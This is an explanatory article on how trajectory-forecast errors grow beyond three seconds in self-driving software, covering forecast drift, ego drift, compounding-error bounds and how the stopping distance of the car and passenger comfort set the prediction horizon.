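# Error growth in trajectory prediction beyond three seconds, and how self-driving planners contain it

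## What a driving forecast is and what drift means

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, means estimating where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car depends on it because stopping and turning take time. At 10 metres per second, an ordinary city speed, a car covers 30 metres in three seconds and 80 metres in eight. One of the first recorded collisions between two self-driving vehicles happened in 2007, when the MIT and Cornell entries hit each other at the DARPA Urban Challenge. *Long-term Prediction of Vehicle Behavior* (Yalamanchi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) traces the crash to a lack of reasoning about what other vehicles intended.

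Forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. A car that acts on its own outputs can also get into trouble that even a perfect forecast of other traffic would not prevent. Researchers often use the same name for both problems. Two terms help distinguish them. The *ego vehicle* is the automated vehicle whose planning is under discussion, and an *agent* is any other road user whose motion its software forecasts.

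### The driving cycle

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual structure of driving software. A perception module estimates the state of the surroundings from sensor data, and a prediction module forecasts what surrounding agents will do. A planning module then computes a trajectory for the ego vehicle, which is a path with a time attached to each point. A controller turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

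A forecast's *horizon* is the number of seconds it reaches ahead. In the experiments of Bouzidi and colleagues, the learned predictors took in one second of past motion and the map within 100 metres, and output a position every tenth of a second for the next six seconds. The same past can lead to a left turn or a straight crossing, so most modern predictors output several alternative trajectories for one agent, each with a probability. These alternatives are called *modes*, and six is a common number. With six modes, a six-second forecast at ten positions per second contains 360 positions for each agent. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset built at Waymo in which 46% of scenes contain more than 32 agents.

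The whole sequence repeats several times a second. *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*, from the open-source driving project Autoware, gives reference rates observed in its system in 2023: ten updates a second each for prediction and planning, 33 for control and 50 for the estimate of the vehicle's own position. The project does not treat these rates as requirements. Delay matters as well as rate, since a slow system plans for a situation that has already changed. If two cars approach each other at 10 metres per second each and the data are 0.2 seconds old, the cars are 4 metres closer than they appear in the planner's input.

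The modules need not be separate programs, but the car still has to forecast the other agents and choose a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that processes the sensor data, predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates trajectories for the vehicle. A separate onboard layer checks those trajectories. Autoware's *Planning* describes a learned planner that can replace the rule-based one without changing the planning component's outputs.

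### One car, one junction

Suppose an ego vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second towards a junction, and its route goes straight on. An oncoming car, travelling at the same speed, is 40 metres from the spot where a left turn would take it across the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle is 55 metres from that spot. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

Perception supplies the oncoming car's position, speed and heading. The predictor outputs two modes. In one, with probability 0.7, the car holds its speed and goes straight. In the other, with probability 0.3, it brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, and turns left. The two modes are half a metre apart after one second, 2 metres after two, and 4.5 metres, about the length of a car, after three. At five and a half seconds the turning car is in the ego vehicle's lane, at the moment the ego vehicle would arrive there at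 its present speed.

Now the planner has to find a trajectory. Bouzidi and colleagues write its task as an optimisation over a fixed number of steps, N:

minimise Σ Jₖ(zₖ, uₖ) + J_N(z_N), subject to zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, uₖ)

Here z is the state of the ego vehicle (its position, speed and heading), u is the control input, and f is a simplified model of how the car responds. Each Jₖ is the penalty for one step, for instance for harsh movements or straying from the route, and J_N is the penalty for the plan's final state. The planner must also respect limits on steering and acceleration, follow traffic rules, and avoid collisions, which it checks for using the forecasts.

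A planner that uses only the most probable mode holds its speed, while one that also accounts for the turn might slow slightly. Either way, the ego vehicle can wait more than three seconds before deciding whether to stop, because braking at 3 metres per second squared stops it from this speed in about 17 metres.

The controller carries out only the first tenth of a second of the plan, then the cycle starts again with new measurements. Engineers call this *receding-horizon planning*, and the time between one plan and the next is the *replanning period*. One second later the oncoming car is doing either 10 metres per second or 9, a difference that perception can detect, and the predictor can shift probability from one mode to the other. With a six-second plan and a period of 0.1 seconds, the car drives one sixtieth of each plan. The rest still matters because planning it keeps the car from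 entering a position that has no safe continuation.

### Open loop and closed loop

Researchers score forecasts in two ways. *Open-loop evaluation* compares a forecast with a recording, and nothing acts on the forecast. For example, *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) provides eleven-second recordings, and the model receives the first five seconds and forecasts the remaining six. In *closed-loop evaluation*, a simulated or real vehicle drives using the forecast, and researchers score what happens, such as collisions, departures from the road and harsh braking.

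The results can differ because a forecast can change the events it predicts. At the junction, if the predictor puts the probability that the oncoming driver will turn left at 0.9, the ego vehicle brakes early, and the driver sees a gap and takes it. If the predictor puts it at 0.1, the ego vehicle keeps going and the driver waits. A recording contains only one of these outcomes, which may not be the one that would follow from the forecast. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this mismatch a dynamics gap. When they ran a range of predictors in a simulated car, they found no strong correlation between the usual accuracy scores on recorded data and the quality of the driving.

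A *rollout* is a trajectory made by feeding a model's own outputs back in as inputs. In software, a predictor can output a position half a second ahead, treat that position as a measurement, and compute the next one. A car also produces a rollout on the road when it plans again from wherever its last plan took it.

### Two problems with one name

*Forecast drift* is the growth in the gap between an agent's predicted and actual positions as the forecast extends further into the future. Ettinger and colleagues measured it in scenes where two road users interact, using a simple learned model without map data. For vehicles, the average error of the best of six forecasts was 0.65 metres over three seconds, 1.66 metres over five and 4.16 metres over eight. Predicting the trajectory step by step can add to such errors. But a model that outputs the whole trajectory at once also drifts, because its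 inputs don't include the other driver's decisions.

*Ego drift* is the ego vehicle's gradual departure from the states its learned driving model was trained on, caused by acting on the model's own outputs. Such a model typically learns from recordings of competent human drivers, who stay near the middle of the lane. If its steering moves the car 2 centimetres too far right at each cycle, then after three seconds the car is 60 centimetres out of place and pointing at the kerb, a situation that hardly occurs in the recordings. The model's next output is then less reliable, and the deviation grows faster. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) describes the same mechanism for steering, where each small mismatch shifts the vehicle's next state and the deviations accumulate.

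That paper calls the effect "compounding error", as does much of the literature on learned driving. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which tests a learned driver in the CARLA simulator, also warns that the learner's small errors lead to states the expert never demonstrated and can compound there. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (Zhao, Tian and Miao, 2026) instead uses "compounding errors" for forecast drift, a weakness of long forecasts of surrounding agents.

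A new measurement keeps an old forecast error from carrying over into the next forecast, but it doesn't undo drift. If the forecast put the oncoming car 5 metres from its true position, the next cycle measures where the car is and starts the new forecast from there. If the ego vehicle has drifted 60 centimetres towards the kerb, the next cycle measures that accurately too, but the ego vehicle is still 60 centimetres out of place.

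*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also gives a classic mathematical account of ego drift. If a learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations its expert encountered, and its mistakes do not affect what comes next, it will make about Tε mistakes in T steps. Because each mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations, the number can reach T²ε. With ε at 1% and twenty steps, that is up to 4 mistakes instead of 0.2. This is the worst case, and a car that recovers easily from a small slip will do much better. In the paper's remedy, DAgger, the learner drives, the expert supplies the right action for the situations that result, and the learner is retrained on the enlarged data.

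A remedy for one kind of drift may not help with the other, or may make it worse. Frequent replanning is a natural remedy for forecast drift, since the car never relies on the distant part of an old forecast. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, tested it on a model that predicts the ego vehicle's own path and was trained only on recorded states. When the simulated car followed a single six-second prediction to the end, it left the road in 1.02% of cases and collided in 2.97%. With a new prediction every half second, it left the road in 5.65% of cases and collided in 3.95%. Each new prediction started from a position that the model's earlier errors had produced.

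Yadav and colleagues then also trained the model on its own drifted states. At the half-second period, the new training cut departures from the road by 67%. It did not change the accuracy of a single six-second prediction, with the top-ranked trajectory ending 7.17 metres from the true position under both kinds of training. The other traffic in these tests followed its recorded paths and could not react to the model's driving, so the collision figures are a rough guide to real driving. The comparison between the two kinds of training is fairer because both models drove in the same traffic.

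Even without forecast drift, a car would not necessarily be safe. Bouzidi and colleagues gave a planner the agents' true recorded futures in 50 difficult scenes, and the simulated car still collided in 12% of them, the same rate as with one of the learned predictors. The planner follows a single forecast and is not a learned model, so ego drift did not cause the collisions either. They came from the planning itself or from recorded agents that could not brake for the ego vehicle.

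### Why three seconds

Much of the research treats three seconds as the border between short and long forecasts. A car has momentum, so its current motion nearly determines where it will go in the next moment. The simplest predictors therefore assume that the driver will hold steering and acceleration constant. *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (2019) calls this assumption "increasingly unrealistic" over longer horizons.

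Yalamanchi and colleagues, then at Uber, estimated that pure physics works for about one second and that learned models do well up to three seconds, which they define as the short term. At five and six seconds, in their tests on 240 hours of driving, a simple rule that made each car follow its lane beat the learned model. The rule had an advantage because the researchers gave it the lane that best matched where the car really went. They scored only sideways error, which leaves out mistakes about speed. The test supports the view that road layout provides much of the information needed for a five-second forecast, if one knows which lane the driver will choose.

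In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) predicted the ego vehicle's own path with a small network that used no cameras or lidar, only the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight. The error at three seconds was 0.41 metres, against 1.65 metres for UniAD, a full system that uses camera images. The command revealed a little about the future, since the researchers derived it from the path the car went on to take, but without it the error was still only 0.49 metres. The result is partly due to the nuScenes dataset, in which cars mostly drive straight. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) make the same point about the data in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, and found that planners with access to the ego vehicle's speed relied mainly on such information.

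Information about a vehicle's surroundings makes forecasts beyond three seconds more accurate. Ettinger and colleagues compared models over eight seconds. Assuming constant velocity gave an average error of 11.0 metres for vehicles, while a learned model that used only past motion had an error of 2.63 metres. Adding the road map reduced that to 1.54 metres, and adding traffic signals and interactions between agents reduced it to 1.34. The comparison overstates how much worse the constant-velocity model would do in everyday traffic, because the dataset favours agents that turn or change speed, and because each learned model had six attempts at a forecast while the constant-velocity model had one.

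Longer forecasts also require more sampled trajectories. In *Context-Aware Timewise VAEs for Real-Time Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2023), the error stopped falling at about 10 samples for a one-second forecast and about 20 for three seconds, but at six seconds it was still falling with 20 samples. Differences between models also appear at longer horizons. In *SAIL* (2026), a new predictor and a baseline performed almost equally at one second, and the gap between them widened as the horizon grew to six seconds.

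The three-second border is a rule of thumb for cars, and it shifts with speed and with the kind of agent. Pedestrians cover far less ground than cars, and when Ettinger and colleagues assumed they walked at constant velocity, the average error over the same eight seconds was 1.55 metres.

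## How a small error grows between three and eight seconds

A forecast starts from slightly wrong measurements of an agent's speed and heading, and from an assumption about what the driver will do next. How fast the error grows depends on which of these is wrong. The table gives the distance between the predicted and true positions of an agent travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), using a predictor that extends the agent's current motion in a straight line.

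| What the predictor has wrong | 3 s | 5 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, by 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 4 m |
| Heading, by 2 degrees | 1.6 m sideways | 2.6 m | 4.2 m |
| A slow turn of half a degree per second | 0.6 m sideways | 1.6 m | 4.2 m |
| Braking at 1 m/s² | 4.5 m | 12.5 m | 32 m |

A fixed error in speed or heading produces a position error proportional to time, so the position error is 2.7 times as large at eight seconds as at three. If the prediction misses braking or turning, the speed or heading error itself grows, and the position error grows with the square of time, by a factor of 7.1 over the same interval. The slow turn causes little position error at three seconds, but by eight seconds it causes as much as the heading error does.

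Lanes on main roads are often about 3.5 metres wide. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in one, has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. A sideways error of 1.6 metres puts the predicted car across the line, and an error of 4.2 metres puts it in the next lane. Errors along the road should be compared with the gap between vehicles. A self-driving car following two seconds behind at this speed has a gap of 30 metres, which is less than the error from eight seconds of unforeseen braking.

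On a straight road the sideways figures overstate the error, because drivers steer back towards the middle of their lane and a predictor with a map can assume that they will. The map is much less useful for predicting speed, so the error in long forecasts on straight roads tends to be mostly in how far along the road the vehicle will be.

Measured errors grow almost as fast as in the braking example. In the Waymo results of Ettinger and colleagues, the average error for vehicles was 6.4 times as large over eight seconds as over three. This is consistent with a predictor that misses changes of speed and direction, but an average over many scenes can grow this way for other reasons.

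*DELTA* (2026) isolates the effect for a racing car. A physics model and a plain extrapolation of the car's motion began with the same error of 3 centimetres. The physics model's error then became larger than the extrapolation's, by 2 centimetres at 0.6 seconds, 13 at 1.2 seconds and 50 at 2 seconds. A test over 0.6 seconds could not have distinguished the two. The paper attributes the pattern to a bias in the model's acceleration, which causes an error in speed and then in position. The gap grew a little faster than the square of time, so a constant bias may not be the whole explanation. Adding a method that learns the bias while the car drives reduced the model's error at 2 seconds by 72% in a fast section of the track.

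### Feeding a model its own output

The table assumes one mistake at the start, but a model that predicts step by step makes a new mistake at every step, and each one becomes part of the next input. Two quantities determine how large the error can get. The first is the one-step error, e, which is the largest error the model can make in one step from the true state. The second is the amplification factor, L, also called a Lipschitz constant. If two states are one metre apart, the true motion leaves them at most L metres apart one step later.

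After one step the error is at most e. During the next step the true motion stretches that error to at most L × e, and the model adds a new error of up to e. Writing E for the error after a given number of steps, the rule is

E(k+1) ≤ e + L · E(k)

and, after K steps,

E(K) ≤ e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

When L is 1, the sum is K × e. Otherwise it equals e (L^K − 1) / (L − 1). The next table uses a one-step error of 2 centimetres and steps of 0.1 seconds.

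| L | Bound at 3 s (30 steps) | Bound at 8 s (80 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 m | 0.39 m |
| 1 | 0.6 m | 1.6 m |
| 1.02 | 0.81 m | 3.9 m |
| 1.05 | 1.3 m | 19 m |

If L is below 1, the motion shrinks old errors, and the total can never exceed e / (1 − L), here 0.4 metres. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. The bounds for L = 1.02 and L = 1.05 differ by about half a metre after 30 steps, which noisy data could easily hide, and by 15 metres after 80 steps.

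When L is above 1, errors in the early steps matter most. At 1.05, a 2-centimetre error in the first step grows to 94 centimetres by step 80, while the same error in the last step stays at 2 centimetres. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that training a model only to predict the next step puts effort in the wrong places, because it gives every step the same weight even though their effects on the final position differ greatly. The mismatch gets worse as the rollout gets longer.

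### Predicting the end point directly

A predictor can avoid this feedback by predicting the state K steps ahead directly from the present situation. Li and colleagues write the largest error of such a model as δ_K, with no amplification term, because the model never takes its own predictions as input. But the task is harder, because a car's path over a tenth of a second is almost a straight line, while eight seconds can include braking, a turn and a wait for a pedestrian.

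Direct prediction has the better guarantee whenever

δ_K < e (1 + L + … + L^(K−1)).

Suppose a direct predictor is never more than 2 metres wrong at eight seconds. With the numbers above, it has the better guarantee if L is 1.02 but the worse one if L is 1. The proof does not establish which method will be more accurate, because δ_K may itself grow quickly with the horizon. Li and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show how fast it grows.

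Their experiments use simulated robots. The direct model takes a starting state and a whole sequence of actions and outputs the final state. The researchers trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps and compared it with two other models. ADM composes short transitions and was trained on sequences of at most three steps. MoSim has the physics of rigid bodies built in and predicts one step at a time. The results below are for a walking humanoid under mostly expert control.

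| Squared error after | 1 step | 16 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 0.28 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| ADM, short training | 0.39 | 28.5 | 49.5 | 51.0 |
| MoSim | 0.69 | 9.3 | 17.5 | 20.4 |

The direct model's squared error also grew 28-fold between one step and 200, so the error itself grew about fivefold. The direct model was not always more accurate than MoSim, which did better at 200 steps on a simulated running cheetah with random actions.

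Much of the direct model's advantage came from longer training sequences. When Li and colleagues retrained ADM on sequences of up to 100 steps, still processing the actions one after another, its normalised error on the humanoid at 200 steps fell from 0.89 to 0.35, close to the direct model's 0.32. But its error at a single step rose from 0.14 to 0.34. That would be a poor trade for a car if it applied to the first second of a forecast, when there is least time to correct a mistake.

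These experiments measure only errors in motion. The simulated physics is deterministic, and the model receives every future action. In traffic, that would mean knowing how another driver will steer and brake for the next eight seconds.

### Why a bound is a poor guide to typical error

The bound assumes that every step makes the largest possible error in the most harmful direction. Real errors vary and partly cancel. In the table row where L is 1, the bound after 80 steps is 1.6 metres. If each 2-centimetre error pointed forwards or backwards at random, the typical total would be 0.02 × √80, or about 0.18 metres. A steady bias like the one in the racing model does not cancel, so it comes much closer to the bound.

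Using one value of L for all steps also overstates how much an error can grow. Take the example of a car described by its position and speed, and assumed to keep that speed. The size of an error is the square root of the sum of the squared position error, in metres, and the squared speed error, in metres per second. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, the worst combination of position and speed error grows by a factor of 1.051. With L = 1.051 and a one-step error of 0.02, the formula gives a bound of 21 metres after 80 steps, but the largest error that can actually occur is less than 7 metres. The formula doesn't account for the fact that a speed error adds the same distance at every step, so the growth is never exponential.

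The general shape of the bound predicted little about how error grew in tests on simulated physics. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four types of model over increasingly long rollouts. MoSim's error grew exponentially, while the errors of the other three changed much less. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell with time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict. The same happens when a forecast car stops at a red light. Over 90 steps, MoSim still had the smallest error on three of the four physics tasks with reported figures, which is possible because an error that starts very small can grow exponentially and stay small for a long time.

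Errors can also level off. In the later robot experiments, ADM's squared error on the cheetah with random actions was 1.86 after 16 steps and 1.79 after 200. A moving body can reach only a certain range of states, which limits how wrong a prediction can be. A car on a road has far more room to move, so the prediction error can keep growing for longer.

Worst cases still matter to a planner because it doesn't sample errors at random. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory warns in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that a planner optimising against an imperfect model may exploit the model's errors, giving a high value to plans that would fail in reality. Suppose a planner compares fifty routes through a junction, and a forecast error makes one gap look two metres longer than it is. That error makes the planner more likely to choose the route through that gap.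 The average forecast error over all fifty routes could be small even if the error on the chosen route is large.

### When the ego vehicle acts on its own errors

The formula also describes ego drift, with e as the sideways slip that a learned steering model adds in each cycle and L as the factor by which the car's existing offset changes from one cycle to the next. If the model's steering removes 5% of the offset each cycle, L is 0.95, and a slip of 2 centimetres per cycle never moves the car more than 40 centimetres, so it stays in its lane. If unfamiliar positions make the steering slightly worse, so that the offset grows by 2% per cycle, the bound reaches 3.9 metres after eight seconds.

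The T²ε bound comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the car is outside its lane. At each of T steps, the learner has a probability of at most ε of making its first mistake, so the probability that it makes any mistake is at most Tε. A mistake can lead to a penalty at every remaining step, for a total of at most T, so the expected total penalty from mistakes is at most Tε × T = T²ε. With ε at 1% and ten steps a second, the bound is 9 after three seconds and 64 after eight.

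The actual number of mistakes can come close to the bound. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which each output depends on the one before, so one slip makes the following outputs wrong until another slip happens to reverse it. With ε at 1%, the expected number of wrong outputs is 3.9 in 30 steps and 20 in 80. If each slip affected only its own step, the expected numbers would be 0.3 and 0.8.

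Errors grow much more slowly when the car can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also proved that if the expert could recover from any slip at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost is at most u × T × ε. If recovery takes two seconds, or 20 steps, the bound at eight seconds is 16, compared with 64 in the general case. ε has to be the learner's error rate in the situations that its own driving produces, which is why researchers train models on states the models themselves have drifted into. A car can usually recover from a slow drift towards the lane line within seconds, but it may not be able to recover from pulling out in front of a truck.

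These results are based on counting mistakes, which makes sense when the learner picks from a list, as in choosing the next word of a text. But a learned model will almost never output exactly the expert's steering angle, so if every mismatch counts as a mistake, ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) centres on this contrast. For discrete choices, it cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that a suitable training objective can remove the effect of the horizon entirely. For continuous actions, it proves that the error can grow exponentially.

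Their result concerns stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves, as with a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. In some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert does exponentially worse in use than on the expert's recordings. The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell the two apart, and each expert's steering would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. However the learner copies the expert, its small errors compound in one of the two systems.

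In a simulation of such a system, a model trained in the ordinary way accumulated large errors. A controller that did nothing had larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and it ended with smaller errors than all the learned models.

The theorem shows that hard systems exist but leaves open whether driving is one of them. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, whereas engineers know quite accurately how a car responds to steering. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, recordings with enough variety are sufficient to avoid the problem, even with ordinary training. Models can also avoid the lower bound by choosing at random among several possible actions, or by committing to a sequence of actions before looking again. But if the system may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth.

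Committing to a sequence in this way is called action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a theoretical justification for it based on stability. While the sequence runs, the learned model's errors cannot feed back into its next decision, and a stable system damps their effect. The paper also proves that adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording can be enough for near-optimal imitation, without asking the expert again later. The noise pushes the expert slightly off course, so the data include recoveries.

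Chunking helps only where the stability assumption holds, and whether it holds can vary from moment to moment. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) describes a test that disturbs one recorded action by about the trained model's typical error, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and checks whether the deviation grows or shrinks. This amounts to estimating L separately for each state. A car with its steering fixed is a borderline case because a small heading error stays constant while the sideways offset grows steadily, as in the 2-degree example.

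### Guessing the wrong intention

In the cases so far, small errors grew gradually, but a small error in judging what a driver intends can suddenly cause a large one. The oncoming car at the junction, for example, may go straight on or turn left. These two futures are 4.5 metres apart after three seconds, 12.5 metres after five and about 40 metres after eight, when the car is either 40 metres beyond the turning or a short way down the side road. If the predictor raises the probability of a turn from 49% to 51%, its most likely forecast for eight seconds ahead moves by about 40 metres, although the evidence has hardly changed.

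In *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, Yao (2026) found that polynomials of moderate degree, which are simple smooth curves, describe recorded traffic movements very accurately. The shape of each path is therefore fairly easy to represent. But the number of plausible paths increases with the prediction horizon, since a car ahead may slow down to yield, keep going or turn.

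If a predictor has to give a single answer and minimises squared error, its best answer is the average of the possible futures. With probabilities of 0.7 for going straight and 0.3 for turning, the average at eight seconds is a position neither car would occupy, 12 metres from the one that goes straight and 28 metres from the one that turns. This also makes it harder to carry direct prediction over from robots to traffic. Li and colleagues suggest that their approach could predict the average future in systems that involve chance, but an average is a poor forecast when the futures divide into separate branches. Their approach could also predict the whole distribution, which would preserve the branches.

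Averaging over many drivers also hides the jumps. Suppose that, out of 100 drivers, three unexpectedly begin to brake each second, at 1 metre per second squared, and that every other forecast is perfect. After three seconds, nine drivers have braked and the average error is 0.14 metres. After eight seconds, 24 have braked and the average is 2.6 metres. The average error rises smoothly on a graph, but at eight seconds 76 of the forecasts have no error and the other 24 are wrong by 11 metres on average.

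Measured errors show a similar split. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examined several predictors on three public datasets and found that their errors fell into a low-error group and a high-error group, and that a scene could move from one to the other over time. The high-error group held between 5.9% and 42.3% of the cases, depending on the model and the data. Wrong guesses of intention would produce this split, but so would difficult scenes or faulty tracking. In the tests for *SAIL*, the predictor's error generally rose with the risk of collision, so large errors tended to occur where they do the most harm.

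Drivers can also behave in ways that a predictor has rarely seen. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests predictors in generated scenes where traffic interacts with emergency vehicles. At five seconds, assuming constant velocity gave an average error of 5.6 metres over seven types of interaction, while seven learned predictors averaged between 7.8 and 14.8 metres. Four of them had trained on another dataset and received no further training for these scenes, so the test partly measures how well they transfer. In three of the seven types, however, at least one learned predictor beat constant velocity. The learned predictors probably did worse overall because they rely on what drivers usually do, which is a poor guide when an ambulance is coming. The benchmark's error measure (root mean square) also gives large misses extra weight, so a few predictions of the wrong manoeuvre can dominate the result.

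Better sensors reduce motion error because a more accurate speed estimate gives a more accurate predicted position eight seconds later, but they help much less with predicting the driver's intention. If the speed estimate may be wrong by 0.5 metres per second, then for at least the first half second a driver who begins to brake at 1 metre per second squared is hard to distinguish from one who keeps going. Before the driver brakes, speed measurements contain no sign of the turn, so the predictor has to rely on the indicator, the car's lane and the layout of the junction. It can still be wrong if the driver has not decided yet.

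## Choosing how far ahead to predict

Every extra second of forecast adds error, so the horizon should be no longer than the planner can use. It should be at least as long as the ego vehicle takes to stop, because other road users can still move into its path while it brakes.

### Stopping time

During a short delay, d, the software is still reacting and the car continues at its full speed, v. Then it brakes with a deceleration a. If a is constant,

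time to stop = d + v / a

distance to stop = v · d + v² / (2a).

If comfortable braking is limited to 4 metres per second squared and begins after a delay of 0.5 seconds, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour (17.9 metres per second) stops in 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 seconds and covers 9 + 40 = 49 metres. The table adds other speeds and an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared, which needs good tyres and a dry road.

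| Speed | Deceleration | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 4 m/s² | 3.9 s | 29 m | 2.2 s |
| 30 mph | 8 m/s² | 2.2 s | 18 m | 1.3 s |
| 40 mph | 4 m/s² | 5.0 s | 49 m | 2.7 s |
| 40 mph | 8 m/s² | 2.7 s | 29 m | 1.6 s |
| 65 mph | 4 m/s² | 7.8 s | 120 m | 4.1 s |
| 65 mph | 8 m/s² | 4.1 s | 67 m | 2.3 s |

The last column is the distance divided by the speed, which is how many seconds away an obstacle is, at unchanged speed, when braking has to begin. This time is shorter than the time the car takes to stop, because a braking car covers the same distance more slowly.

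A three-second forecast covers an emergency stop from 40 mph. It also shows an obstacle just in time for a comfortable stop from that speed, but the forecast ends while the car is still moving at 7.9 metres per second. A pedestrian who steps out in the last two seconds of the stop could force the car to brake harder. From 65 mph, a three-second forecast does not cover even an emergency stop, and it shows an obstacle too late for a comfortable one.

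Official British figures imply slightly weaker emergency braking. Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* reproduces the Highway Code's braking distances, 24 metres from 40 mph and 75 metres from 70 mph, which imply a deceleration of about 6.6 metres per second squared. At that rate, and with the same half-second delay, a stop takes 2.6 seconds from 30 mph and 3.2 seconds from 40 mph, so three seconds is enough at 30 mph and slightly short at 40 mph. The Highway Code assumes a human reaction time of 0.67 seconds, but according to the road safety charity Brake, the research organisation TRL concluded from the academic literature that the average is 1.5 seconds. At 40 mph, a machine that reacts in half a second would travel about 18 metres less before braking than that average driver.

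*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour, supports both assumptions. It classes a collision as an imminent risk, which calls for an emergency manoeuvre, if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot avoid it, so a deceleration of 4 falls within ordinary braking. Assuming a deceleration of 5, it requires sensors to detect objects 90 metres ahead for a top speed of 100 kilometres an hour and 150 metres ahead for 130. At each speed, that distance allows about half a second of travel before braking begins. Including that half second, the stops would take 6.1 and 7.7 seconds.

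These figures are for a stationary obstacle. When a slower car cuts in, the regulation's rule has the same form as the warning column, v/(2a) + d, but v is the difference in speed, a is 6 metres per second squared and d is 0.35 seconds. For a car that cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second slower, the warning is 1.2 seconds.

Heavy trucks need much longer horizons. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) puts the stopping distance of a fully loaded truck at 120 kilometres an hour at 150 to 200 metres or more, which it converts to 4.5 to 6 seconds of look-ahead. The stop itself would last longer, about 8.5 to 11.5 seconds with a half-second delay, because the truck slows as it brakes. The paper also notes that the labels in most driving datasets end 70 to 100 metres from the vehicle, and a truck at that speed covers 80 metres in only 2.4 seconds. A long horizon is of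 little use for agents that the truck has not yet detected, and when existing models were tested on the paper's own highway recordings, their performance on 3D perception tasks fell by between 31% and 99% beyond 150 metres.

### What a perfect forecast is worth

The time a car needs to stop sets a minimum horizon, but a car that sees a conflict earlier can slow down gently instead of stopping. *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2024) measures how much this helps. In its simulations, a pedestrian crossed from the right in plain view, a situation that accounts for 22.8% of collisions between cars and pedestrians in the accident data it cites. The simulations covered every combination of three car speeds (30, 40 and 50 kilometres an hour), 22 horizons from 0 to 20 seconds and 100 walking speeds, 6,600 runs in all. The walking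 speeds were drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.34 metres per second. If the car did not react, it hit a pedestrian walking at the average speed.

| Car's speed | Shortest horizon without collisions | Horizon with least delay | Horizon with most comfortable braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.8 s | 8 s | 10 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.2 s | 7 s | 15 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.6 s | 8 s | 15 s |

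The collision figures are close to the warning times from the formula, which are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 seconds with a half-second delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared.

The study used a much stricter limit for comfort than 4 metres per second squared, counting braking as comfortable only below 0.89 and as highly uncomfortable above 1.89. At 0.89, braking to a standstill takes 9.4 seconds from 30 kilometres an hour and 15.6 seconds from 50, and comfort peaked at roughly those horizons. Long horizons are therefore better for comfort largely because such gentle braking takes so long.

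At 50 kilometres an hour, the average delay peaked at 17.5% with a horizon of 1.8 seconds and fell to 9.8% at 8 seconds. A car with almost no forecast probably loses little time because it hardly reacts, while one with a two-second forecast reacts to every conflict but has to brake hard.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues then rescaled comfort and efficiency to run from 0 to 100 and combined them. Among the horizons without collisions, they chose the one with the smallest total squared shortfall from the best value of each measure. With equal weights for both measures and all three speeds, this was 11.8 seconds, which they recommend as a general guideline for driving among crossing pedestrians. Changing the weights changed the result considerably, to 7.9 seconds for a food delivery vehicle without passengers and 14.8 seconds for a taxi whose passenger is in no hurry.

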